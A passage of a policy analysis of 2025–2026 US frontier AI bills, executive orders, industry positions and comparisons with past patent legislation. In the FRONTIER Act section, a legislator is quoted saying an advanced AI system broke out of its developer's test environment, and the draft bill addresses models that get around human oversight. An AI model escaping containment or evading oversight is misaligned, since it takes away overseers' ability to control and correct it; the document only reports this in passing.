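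The supporters wanted different things, judging by their comments in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Industry Leaders, Policy Experts Back Chairman Cruz’s AI Policy Framework*. Meta liked that many kinds of business could use the waivers, "not just a select few". Microsoft thanked Cruz and said it looked forward to working on the bill, but did not clearly endorse it. A start-up group praised the bill as a step against a "50-state patchwork" of AI laws, though the waivers would not have affected state laws.

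Carnegie Mellon was the only university on the list. In a one-sentence comment, it said that the act built on "the power of AI Testbeds", facilities where researchers and companies try out AI systems, and would speed up the use of new discoveries. Carnegie Mellon has a large engineering and robotics programme, so it has an obvious interest in easier testing. It did not comment on state laws or catastrophic risk, so its presence on the list with Meta and Andreessen Horowitz is weak evidence that it shared their view of frontier regulation. Cruz could still present the list as support from universities as well as industry.

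### The order of December 11, 2025

Republican leaders in the House tried again that autumn, this time by attaching a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill. They gave up in early December because they still lacked the votes. President Trump then signed an executive order on December 11 directing federal agencies to act against state laws without waiting for Congress.

The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list the state laws it considered too burdensome, and states with listed laws could lose some federal broadband money, the same threat Cruz had used in June. The order also directed White House advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI rules, except in areas such as child safety, data centres and the states' own purchases of AI.

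An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The task force would have to persuade a judge that a law was unconstitutional or conflicted with an existing federal one, and Congress had not passed a frontier AI statute for SB 53 to conflict with. The order suggested arguing, among other things, that state AI laws unlawfully burden interstate commerce. Andreessen Horowitz had made the same argument against SB 1047 in August 2024, citing the 2023 Supreme Court decision *National Pork Producers v. Ross*. California won that case and kept its ban on selling pork from pigs raised in very small pens, though most of the justices said that courts may weigh a state law's burden on commerce against its local benefits.

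The order could still discourage legislators, since a state might drop a bill rather than defend it in court or lose broadband money. But Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act little more than a week after the order.

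## 2026: Federal frontier AI bills and the companies for and against them

President Trump's December 2025 order could not cancel state AI laws, so supporters of a national standard went back to Congress. In 2026, six House members introduced a detailed frontier AI bill, three senators negotiated over another, and Anthropic circulated its own draft. Congress passed none of them. Most of the drafts would have made large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The main disputes were over who should check the plans, who could stop a release, and whether states could still write their own rules.

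### Illinois and the June executive order

Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in May, and it became law in July. Its requirement for yearly outside audits made preemption more consequential, because a federal law barring stricter state rules would now remove that requirement as well as the states' disclosure rules, which most large developers could tolerate.

In early June, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Companies could decline a review or release a model regardless of the findings. State laws stayed in force.

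### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, days after the order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them.

The draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework explaining how they judged whether a model could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The framework would also have had to cover how they protected model weights and responded to incidents, and the risks of models used inside the company, including a model that got around human oversight. Developers would have reported incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, and outside auditors licensed by the center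 would have audited the developers. Fines could have reached $1 million a day.

The table of contents of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) lists a section protecting whistleblowers but none on emergency orders, so no official would have gained the power to block a release. Most of the other sections concern schools, job training, labour statistics, cybersecurity and research. Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute for AI Policy guessed in *Congress moves at tech pace* that the sponsors included them to win votes.

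The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still have enforced laws on how people use or deploy AI. According to Trahan's office, the main laws blocked would have been California's rule that developers summarise their training data, part of its law on labelling AI-generated content, and the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The office said the bill would "federalize" the safety laws, but Roll Call pointed out that the text did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

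Safety groups immediately attacked the ceiling. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called it a "generational mistake", and his group ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported other objections. The presidents of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union gave the draft a "hard no". Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter". Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, said the draft traded away child safety and civil rights laws "for nothing in return".

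Haworth overstated the case, since the draft left laws on use in place and offered federal audits in exchange. But developing a model is hard to separate from deploying it. If a state required companies to train chatbots not to encourage self-harm, a developer could argue that the state was regulating development.

The sponsors offered companies relief from state rules in return for federal oversight, and each side objected to what it would have to concede. NetChoice, a technology trade group, warned that the audits could expose trade secrets. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, supported the audits but opposed the preemption of state rules.

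### The FRONTIER Act

The same six members introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23. It drops the whistleblower protections and the sections on jobs, schools and cybersecurity, narrows the preemption clause, and adds a power to suspend dangerous models. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's test environment that week.

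#### Duties

The bill's duties depend on a developer's size, measured over the previous three years. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay for a yearly audit of its compliance. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would need continuous assessment by a licensed "independent verification organization".

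Each higher tier requires revenue as well as spending, so a laboratory that had spent $5 billion on training but sold nothing would fall into the lowest tier and would not need a safety framework, however capable its models were. The sponsors wanted to protect start-ups, but the test can treat a well-funded research company the same way.

Under the California law, a company decides what its framework contains. The FRONTIER Act would instead have a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security set minimum requirements within 180 days, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Each violation could cost up to $1 million per day, so a 30-day violation could cost up to $30 million, compared with California's cap of $1 million.

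The auditor would check whether a company had followed its own framework, while the verification organization would judge whether the framework and the company's other safeguards were good enough. The bill defines them as good enough if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

That standard is hard to apply because nobody can currently measure the probability of a catastrophe to within a few percentage points. Suppose a developer expects a model to bring $50 billion in benefits. If the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe is 2 percent, the expected loss is $20 billion and the model passes. If the chance is 6 percent, the expected loss is $60 billion and the model fails.

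Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the developer would make this calculation itself before releasing a risky model, and would have a strong incentive to favour release. Licensed evaluators would offer some protection, but only at the largest companies. Each developer would choose its own evaluator, so the evaluators would depend on developers for their fees.

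OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework proposed evaluations of severe risks, comparable transparency reports, third-party audits and a "procurement gate", meaning conditions on sales to the government. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, identified a related weakness in the blueprint, which is that these requirements rely on evaluation methods that do not yet exist. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by having each verification organization propose its own benchmarks, which the Under Secretary would have to approve before granting a licence. Methods could then improve without a new law, but the bill does not provide the missing methods itself.

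#### Who could stop a release

*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", and it sets out the procedure in detail.

Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on March 1. The developer has until March 11 to ask for a hearing, at which the government must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The Secretary then has 30 days to decide, so a developer that used its full ten days would get an answer by April 10. The provisional order expires by April 15 unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it on a fresh finding.

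Courts could not review the provisional order until a final one existed, except on constitutional grounds. A company could therefore lose a product for about six weeks before a judge considered whether the government had the facts right. If the Secretary let the provisional order expire, a court might never rule. The bill limits that danger by barring a second provisional order based on the same facts. Violating an order could bring fines of $10 million a day and, if the violation was deliberate, up to ten years in prison.

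As a protection for developers, no other official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure.

The orders would be much less effective against open models. They would cover modified copies of a suspended model, but would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people knowingly acting with them. Anyone else who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them.

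#### What states would lose

The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. States could still enforce general laws, regulate the companies and people who use AI, protect children, and decide how their own agencies buy and use it. The official summary lists existing California, New York and Illinois statutes as the clause's targets, even though the clause says "new."

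ARI complained that loose drafting could let the clause also override laws protecting patients and consumers, and the text partly supports this complaint. Its definition of incident reporting covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", including the failure of a safeguard, and is not limited to catastrophic incidents. If a state required developers to report failures of a medical chatbot's safeguards, a company could argue that the federal law overrode the requirement.

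Timing was another problem. The ceiling would take effect immediately, but the new evaluators could not start work until the Commerce Department had written licensing rules and approved the first applicants, which ARI expected to take years. The ceiling also had no end date, whereas the June draft's would have expired after three years.

State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and sue companies that broke the federal rules. But if the US Attorney General sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to pause during the federal one.

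### Supporters with reservations

The changes won over some critics, including Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft because its preemption was too broad. It backed the July bill once the sponsors had limited preemption to catastrophic risk, according to *ICYMI* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. This is good evidence that the group had objected more to the scope of preemption than to the duties.

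Trahan's office also published a list of favourable comments, *What They're Saying*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", but thought passing it would be "a pretty heavy lift". Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, liked the bill's focus on a handful of companies. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, one of the groups behind California's SB 1047, said that important issues remained.

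Everyone on the sponsor's list of supporters works for a research institute, an advocacy group or a body that promotes outside verification. The list includes no AI developers or technology trade associations. A sponsor's list naturally leaves out opponents, but the kinds of supporters on it are still informative.

TechNet, a trade group of technology executives, welcomed "the continued evolution of the conversation" and called the June draft a "constructive starting point", but endorsed neither text. The Information Technology Industry Council endorsed a different House measure, the AI Security and Innovation Act. House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act* describes that bill as improving coordination between government and industry and promoting secure AI. The summary mentions no duties for developers, preemption of state laws or power over releases.

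House leaders sent the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action.

### The Senate talks

The main Senate effort involved fewer people and never produced a public text. Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating the terms. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised a Reuters report based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks.

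Their bill would have created a duty of care, legally requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could have blocked the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could have challenged those decisions in federal court. The bill would also have overridden state AI laws. The senators disagreed about testing. Klobuchar said any agreement had to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models.

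A duty of care is broader than the House bill's list of tasks. A company could publish a framework, pass its audit and report every incident on time, and still breach the duty if it designed a model carelessly. The duty is also less certain, because nobody would know exactly what it required until regulators or courts applied it.

Thune's participation mattered because the majority leader controls floor time, and that control had sunk the 2014 bill on patent trolls. Cruz had cancelled a committee vote on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety legislation.

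On September 16, twenty groups wrote to Thune and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, asking for safety standards written by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal floor that states could exceed. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published the letter. The other signers included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, Public Citizen, the Future of Life Institute and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Encode and Public Knowledge also signed, although both had praised a House bill that set a ceiling. These two groups evidently preferred a floor but would consider a narrow ceiling in exchange for strong federal duties.

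By late September the senators' talks had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that Cruz and Klobuchar had ruled out committee action before the election. Cruz said he was frustrated and that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress.

Cruz also blocked a Senate Democratic bill to create an AI Safety Board. Democrats could not pass a bill of their own while he opposed it, and he needed their votes to pass a ceiling.

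Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, published her own principles on October 7. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported that she wanted the federal government to take part in testing, which had divided Cruz and Klobuchar.

### The White House accord and Anthropic's draft

While Congress debated, leading developers reached a voluntary accord with the White House. Such accords create no legal duties, override no state laws and give no one the power to block a release. The groups that wrote to the Senate in September acknowledged that voluntary agreements had improved visibility somewhat, but said such commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow".

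On October 16 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web described its terms in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Outside evaluators would not have needed a government licence. The government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

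Safety advocates called Anthropic's draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and they were right about both evaluators and blocking models. If officials concluded that a new model was helping people make a biological weapon, the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department suspend it that day and defend the decision later. Under Anthropic's draft, people could keep using the model until a judge agreed to block it. Judges can issue emergency orders within hours if the evidence is strong, so the delay might be short. But early evidence about a new model's dangers is often disputed, and uncertainty would favour the company.

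Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the company, long known for promoting safety, was on the defensive. Anthropic's position on court orders before harm occurs was fairly consistent. In 2024 it disliked a clause in SB 1047 that let California's attorney general seek such orders, and its 2026 draft accepted them if the danger was imminent. Its position on preemption is harder to reconcile with its record. It endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, and a year later, in the leaked draft, it asked Congress to displace at least some state laws. However, Anthropic had always said it would prefer a federal law, and a company can support a state statute as a stopgap.

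### After the midterms

Democrats won control of Congress in November and will take over in January 2027. The FRONTIER Act will lapse on January 3 unless it passes first. Cantwell is in line to replace Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee. But Trump remains president, and most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate.

On November 19 Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The revision made the federal rules a minimum for states instead of a maximum, which would let the Illinois audit requirement survive. It would also have the government assign evaluators to developers, which would largely remove evaluators' incentive to be lenient in order to be rehired.

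The same day, Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, introduce outside checks, and impose civil fines. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also describes "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy liked that it left room for Utah to set its own safeguards. Beyer said the three were still collecting advice on the text and working with the responsible committees.

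Both November proposals dropped preemption, the main thing the June and July bills had offered developers. The timing suggests that the elections played a part, since Democrats who expect to run the committees have less need to trade preemption for Republican support. Maloy's involvement shows that some Republicans also prefer a federal minimum that states can exceed. Without preemption, developers have little reason to lobby for either bill.

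The table compares the year's main measures.

| Measure | Main duties | State laws | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (law since July) | Safety framework, incident reports, yearly outside audit | Bars local AI rules | Nobody |
| June executive order | None; federal reviews are voluntary | No effect | Nobody |
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Framework, incident reports, licensed auditors | Three-year ceiling on rules for developing models | Nobody |
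| FRONTIER Act (July) | Duties rise with size, up to continuous assessment by a licensed evaluator | Permanent ceiling on three catastrophic-risk subjects | Secretary of Commerce, with court review after a final order |
| Senate negotiators' bill (September) | Duty of care | Overridden | The government, subject to challenge in court |
| White House accord | Voluntary commitments | No effect | Nobody |
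| Anthropic's draft (October) | Evaluators need no licence | Some overridden | A court, at the government's request |
| FRONTIER Act revision (November) | Government assigns the evaluators | Floor | Secretary of Commerce in the July version; revised text still to come on November 19 |
| SAFE AI Act outline (November) | Framework, incident reports, outside checks | Floor | The government, in an emergency |

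### Where companies and other groups stand

Some organisations commented directly on the 2026 bills. Others had set out their views on earlier measures, so the second column names the measure each one addressed.

| Group | Measure and year | Position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own federal blueprint, 2026 | Supports severe-risk evaluations, transparency reports and third-party audits under federal law |
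| Anthropic | Its own draft bill, 2026 | Supports unlicensed evaluators, blocking only through a court, and some preemption |
| Google | SB 1047, 2024 | Opposed |
| Meta | Cruz's AI framework, 2025 | Supported; also called California's SB 53 a positive step |
| Microsoft | Cruz's AI framework, 2025 | Thanked Cruz without clearly endorsing his bill |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Cruz's AI framework, 2025 | Supported; opposes state rules on how companies develop models |
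| TechNet | FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Welcomed the bill without endorsing it |
| Information Technology Industry Council | AI Security and Innovation Act, 2026 | Endorsed |
| Chamber of Commerce | Cruz's AI framework, 2025 | Supported; had opposed SB 1047 |
| Teachers' and flight attendants' unions | Great American AI Act, 2026 | Opposed |
| Consumer and safety groups | Letter to the Senate, 2026 | 20 groups want government standards, mandatory audits and a federal floor |
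| Trial lawyers | FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Not on the sponsors' list of supporters; did not sign the September letter |
| State attorneys general | Moratorium on state AI laws, 2025 | 40 opposed it |

OpenAI and Anthropic have moved furthest from general principles to specific duties. Both accept some form of outside evaluation, which OpenAI did not offer when it opposed SB 1047. This may cost them little, since large developers can afford evaluators more easily than smaller rivals can. Their acceptance also leaves open terms that would determine an evaluation's value, such as who picks the evaluator and what happens after a bad report.

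TechNet worded its position carefully, as one would expect from an association whose members disagree. The Information Technology Industry Council's choice is more revealing, since it endorsed a bill that would help companies coordinate with the government and, judging by the bill's official summary, would not regulate them.

The unions opposed the June draft over more than safety. Their presidents called it a giveaway to the AI industry at the expense of American workers, even though it contained a title on jobs and training. That title relied mostly on studies, data collection and scholarships. If the sponsors added it partly to attract unions, they misjudged what unions wanted.

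Trial lawyers helped to stop the 2014 patent bill because they feared that fee shifting would spread to other kinds of cases. A clause in the FRONTIER Act could also worry them, because it would protect licensed evaluators from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed. Victims could sue evaluators only over death or serious injury caused by "willful misconduct", and would have to prove their case by clear and convincing evidence. An evaluator that had followed the government's rules could not be found to have committed such misconduct. The clause does not cover developers, so victims could still sue them under ordinary state law.

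State attorneys general would gain a federal statute to enforce and better information than most states could obtain alone. But they would lose any frontier statutes of their own, and their cases would have to wait whenever the federal government sued first. Illinois's attorney general would give up more than the attorney general of a state with no frontier law.

### Money in the elections

The companies and their executives also spent money on elections. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a super PAC that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. It favours one national standard over separate state laws. On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

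Carson, the head of ARI, also helps lead Public First. His group criticised the FRONTIER Act for overriding state laws, which Anthropic's draft would also have done in part. The donation evidently did not oblige the two sides to agree, but the connection is relevant to anyone reading either side's statements.

The sums are promises and announcements, so they do not show how much was spent on any race. Super PACs such as Leading the Future must report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission. Public First Action is a nonprofit and generally does not have to name its donors, so the official filings cover Leading the Future more fully than its opponents.

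The Democratic victory is weak evidence about which side's money worked. Both networks set out to support candidates from both parties, and voters had many reasons unrelated to AI for choosing a party. A better test will be how the members the networks supported vote when the new Congress considers preemption.

### Drug makers, banks and insurers

Companies that use AI without building frontier models have taken little part in the debate over these bills. No drug maker, bank or insurer appears on Trahan's list of FRONTIER Act supporters or among the signers of the September letter. The Chamber of Commerce has members in all three industries, so its support for Cruz's framework comes closest to a shared position, but that framework dealt mainly with relief from federal rules.

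The bills gave these industries little reason to lobby. The FRONTIER Act covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A drug company's protein-design model would normally fall outside it, because such models are trained on specialised data for one kind of task. The bill also lets states go on regulating the use of AI, so an insurer that uses a model to set premiums would face the same state rules on discrimination with or without preemption.

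The definition of a frontier model counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, so a bank that downloaded a very large open model and trained it further might count as a frontier developer. It would only have to file incident reports and, if it offered the model to outsiders, publish a report on it.

Emergency orders could matter more. A bank that had built its fraud checks on a model could lose it overnight if the Commerce Department suspended the model. The FRONTIER Act gives the developer, but not its customers, the right to a hearing. Banks and insurers that come to depend on one developer's model would have a reason to ask for notice or a transition period.

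## Which lessons from the patent bills hold for AI

Congress has argued over patent bills for more than twenty years and over frontier AI bills for about three. The patent record is long enough to suggest rules about when industries can pass or stop a law, and these rules can be tested against the AI record from 2023 to 2026.

### Thirteen patent bills

The table covers thirteen bills. The second column names the groups that pressed for each bill's main provisions. Drug makers, technology firms and universities "agreed" if the main associations of all three supported the bill, or had stopped fighting it, by the time it reached its furthest stage. The most disputed provision is the one that opponents attacked most at the time. A bill reintroduced with much the same text counts once, at the furthest stage it reached. Companion bills in the two chambers count separately unless one became law.

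| Bill | Who wanted it | Did the three groups agree? | Most disputed provision | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 2795 (2005) | Technology firms | No | Damages and injunctions: kept | Never left committee |
| H.R. 1908 (2007) | Technology firms, banks | No | Apportionment: softened | Passed the House, 220–175 |
| S. 1145 (2007) | Technology firms, banks | No | Apportionment: kept | Approved in committee, 13–5 |
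| S. 515 (2009) | Both coalitions | Partly | Apportionment: dropped | Approved in committee, 15–4 |
| America Invents Act (2011) | Both coalitions | Mostly | Damages: dropped | Law |
| Innovation Act (2013, 2015) | Technology firms, retailers, banks | No | Fee shifting: kept | Passed the House, 325–91 |
| S. 1720 (2013) | Technology firms, retailers, banks | No | Fee shifting: left out, then back in the talks | Withdrawn before a committee vote |
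| PATENT Act (2015) | Technology firms, retailers, banks | No | Fee shifting: softened | Approved in committee, 16–4 |
| STRONGER Patents Act (2017, 2019) | Patent owners | No | Limits on inter partes review: kept | Subcommittee hearing |
| PERA (2022, 2023, 2025) | Patent owners | No | End of the courts' eligibility exceptions: kept | Full committee hearing |
| PREVAIL Act (2023, 2025) | Patent owners | No | Higher burden of proof for challengers: kept | Approved in committee, 11–10 |
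| CREATES Act (2016–2019) | Generic drug makers | Only drug makers had a stake | None stands out | Law |
| Affordable Prescriptions for Patients Act (2019–2026) | Senators worried about drug prices | Only drug makers had a stake | FTC power over patent thickets: dropped for a cap | Passed the Senate, 2024 and 2026 |

Several of these codes are debatable. The largest groups on both sides endorsed the America Invents Act, but the Innovation Alliance never did, and some universities still opposed it after the House committee vote. S. 515 addressed most of the biotech industry's complaints, but many technology companies disliked what was left, so "partly" could as easily be "no". S. 1720 began without fee shifting, but senators spent the spring of 2014 trying to add it. The PATENT Act's sponsors softened fee shifting and then ran into a dispute over inter partes review, which might be the better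 choice for that row.

Hindsight is a bigger problem. Anyone who codes these bills already knows how they ended, and can easily assume that the provision the two sides were still fighting over at the end had been the most disputed all along.

The thirteen bills belong to four campaigns, over damages, patent trolls, stronger patents and drug prices. Bills within a campaign shared sponsors, lobbyists and often text, so the thirteen are not independent cases.

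The table also leaves out bills that no industry fought over, such as one that cut Patent Office fees for small inventors. The Lobby News' *Unleashing American Innovators Act of 2022* reports that the Senate passed that bill by unanimous consent in December 2022. Congress put it into the year-end spending law. Including every such bill would make Congress look much more productive.

### Agreement among the industries

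The patent record suggests that Congress will not pass a broad law while the main industries it affects are fighting over it. The first eleven bills in the table proposed changes to patent rules in every industry. The only one that became law was also the only one on which the three groups mostly agreed. If agreement and passage were unrelated, there would still be a one in eleven (9 percent) chance of this match. Counting S. 515 as a second agreed bill raises the chance to 18 percent, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

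The AI record is consistent with the rule but is only weak evidence for it. Developers have not united behind any frontier bill, and Congress has passed none. But most bills fail, so Congress might have passed none even if developers' views did not matter.

Agreement among industries is a poor guide to whether they will succeed, because they can still lose to governors, parents' groups or the lawmakers who control spending. Most large technology companies and their trade groups supported the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, with Anthropic as the main exception, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In a smaller dispute over patent reform in 2011, patent owners, technology firms and the administration all wanted the Patent Office to keep the fees it collected, but two House committee chairmen stopped them.

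The NO FAKES Act, which would give people a federal right over AI copies of their voice and likeness, is another case. In June 2026 IPO listed YouTube, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the trade associations of the record and film industries among the bill's supporters. By mid-August it had cleared one committee.

State AI laws fit a weaker version of the rule, in which the main companies only have to tolerate a law, as most large developers did with SB 53. New York's legislature passed a stricter RAISE Act than the companies liked, but the governor made legislators weaken it.

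### A large majority in one chamber

Three of the eleven broad patent bills passed the House. The Senate never voted on two of them, H.R. 1908 and the Innovation Act. It passed the third, the America Invents Act, but it had approved its own version by 95 to 5 before the House voted. A House majority is therefore weak evidence of what the Senate will do unless the Senate has already acted.

The House vote on the Innovation Act was an especially misleading forecast of the bill's prospects in the Senate. The House Judiciary Committee approved the bill 33 to 5, according to *Legislative Bulletin* (2013), and the full House passed it easily. The vote on an amendment to remove fee shifting was a better forecast. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Innovation Act, Senate to Consider Companion Legislation* reported that the amendment lost by only 199 to 213. Eight switched votes would have removed the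 provision, which universities feared and senators could not settle the following spring.

Supporters of patent bills have repeatedly taken momentum as a sign that the bills would advance. When the Innovation Act returned in February 2015, Patent Progress expected both chambers to vote on it during that Congress (*House Introduces Bill Aimed at Disarming Patent Trolls*, 2015), but neither did. IPWatchdog saw "renewed momentum" behind changes to patent eligibility and Patent Office challenges (*The IP Legislation That Shaped 2025 and Prospects for the New Year*, 2025), but eight months later PERA and PREVAIL were still in committee. Foley & Lardner was more accurate in 2007. On the day the House passed H.R. 1908, the firm warned that the Senate would be difficult because several amendments on the same disputes had narrowly failed in committee there.

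The only AI test so far is the moratorium on state AI laws, which the House approved as part of a large budget bill and never voted on separately. About six weeks later, the Senate voted almost unanimously to remove it. As with fee shifting, the vote on the whole bill did not show how little support the disputed provision had.

Senate votes are no better a guide to what the House will do. The Senate passed the cap on biologic patents in July 2024, and the House never took it up in that Congress. In January 2026 the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let people sue over sexual images of them that others made or shared without consent, including deepfakes. In August, IPO still listed it as waiting in the House. None of the frontier safety bills had a floor vote in either chamber, so the rule can't yet be applied to them.

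### A respected ally

Universities gave drug makers political cover in 2014, because a senator could more comfortably oppose a bill on behalf of the state's public university than on behalf of a drug company. But universities had a financial interest too. *Universities*, an essay on the effects of the Bayh-Dole Act, describes their conduct on patent policy as hard to explain except as the pursuit of revenue. This kind of cover depends on a group's reputation, and a group with money at stake can still provide it.

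The PATENT Act is a partial test of how much drug makers needed the political cover that universities gave them. Its sponsors met much of the universities' complaint, which left PhRMA and BIO arguing for an exemption that would help only drug makers. The bill still never reached the floor. The universities were useful allies, but drug makers could evidently stop a bill without them.

In the fight over SB 1047, start-ups and professors who worked on open models did something similar for Meta and the venture investors. Their influence on the outcome is unclear. Newsom based his veto message on a different objection, that the bill regulated models by size, but he asked Fei-Fei Li, one of the bill's critics, to help design its replacement.

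In the moratorium fight, the best-regarded groups opposed the technology companies. Musicians, children's safety groups and state attorneys general gave senators from both parties a reason to vote no that was unrelated to frontier AI. The clearest case is Marsha Blackburn, who changed her mind and who represents Tennessee, where the music industry is a large employer. The rule holds only in the general sense that sympathetic groups help whichever side they join, since they helped the side that wanted less legislation in the patent fights and the side that wanted states to keep legislating in 2025.

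### Dropping the disputed provision

The America Invents Act is the best evidence that dropping the most disputed provision gets the rest passed, but it became law 29 months after Leahy gave up apportionment in April 2009, and after an election and a change of committee chairman. The cap on biologic patents is a closer match, because the bill passed the Senate after its sponsors had replaced the FTC's proposed power over patent thickets with the cap. Neither case shows that a concession is enough. When the PATENT Act's sponsors softened fee shifting, opponents turned to inter partes review.

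California and New York followed the rule, and both enacted laws that neither require outside audits nor ban risky releases. But Illinois enacted an outside audit requirement in 2026, after both states had dropped theirs. A provision that defeats a bill in one state can pass in another two years later, partly because developers have had time to get used to it.

In Congress, the FRONTIER Act is a harder test of the patent rule, because its most disputed clause, the ceiling on state laws, was also the one developers wanted most. The July bill narrowed the ceiling and won over Public Knowledge. The November revision replaced it with a floor. If the patent rule holds, that change should make the rest of the bill easier to pass, but it also took away developers' main reason to support the bill.

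Technology companies accepted a patent law with no apportionment clause in 2011 because the Federal Circuit was already giving them much of what the clause would have. AI developers have no comparable source for a ceiling. A sponsor who wants to drop a disputed clause should therefore ask whether the side that wanted it can get the same thing elsewhere. If not, that side may well stop supporting the bill.

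### Public anger

Anger about drug prices has advanced only narrow bills, and slowly. The CREATES Act became law, and the cap on biologic patents has passed the Senate twice, but most other bills have stalled. LaPointe reported that senators at the November 2026 hearing agreed that drugs cost too much, but that agreement did not produce a bill they could pass.

One reason is that a well-organised industry and its allies can contest the facts. At that hearing, a patients' group said that 74 percent of the drug patents issued from 2005 to 2015 were for products already on the market. IPPI answered that patents on new uses and formulations always cover existing drugs and do not stop anyone from copying the original product, and that generics fill about 90 percent of American prescriptions. The reply is fair about the average drug, but patients angry about prices are mostly thinking of the 10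 percent of prescriptions that generics do not fill.

The AI law that best fits this rule is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. The act criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI deepfakes, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them. Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar led it in the Senate. A year later they were negotiating over frontier models and could not agree on testing. The subject was harder, though they were no less willing to work together. Deepfakes had identifiable victims who could testify, and the duty on companies was easy to describe. Frontier models have not yet caused a catastrophe that anyone could testify about, and the duty to prevent one is hard to put into words.

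So the rule fails where AI safety advocates would most like it to work. Public concern about powerful AI helps members of Congress introduce bills, but it has not yet produced even a narrow federal statute on catastrophic risk.

Public concern has a better record of stopping legislation than of passing it. Worry about health costs slowed PERA in July 2026, and Law360's *PTAB Reform Bill Won't Help Cut Drug Prices, Groups Say* reported that ten think tanks and consumer groups opposed a Senate bill on challenges to patents at the Patent Office. Worry about children and artists did much to defeat the moratorium. This fits Baumgartner and colleagues' work on lobbying, which found that defenders of existing policy usually have the advantage.

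### Where AI law differs from patent law

#### States can act

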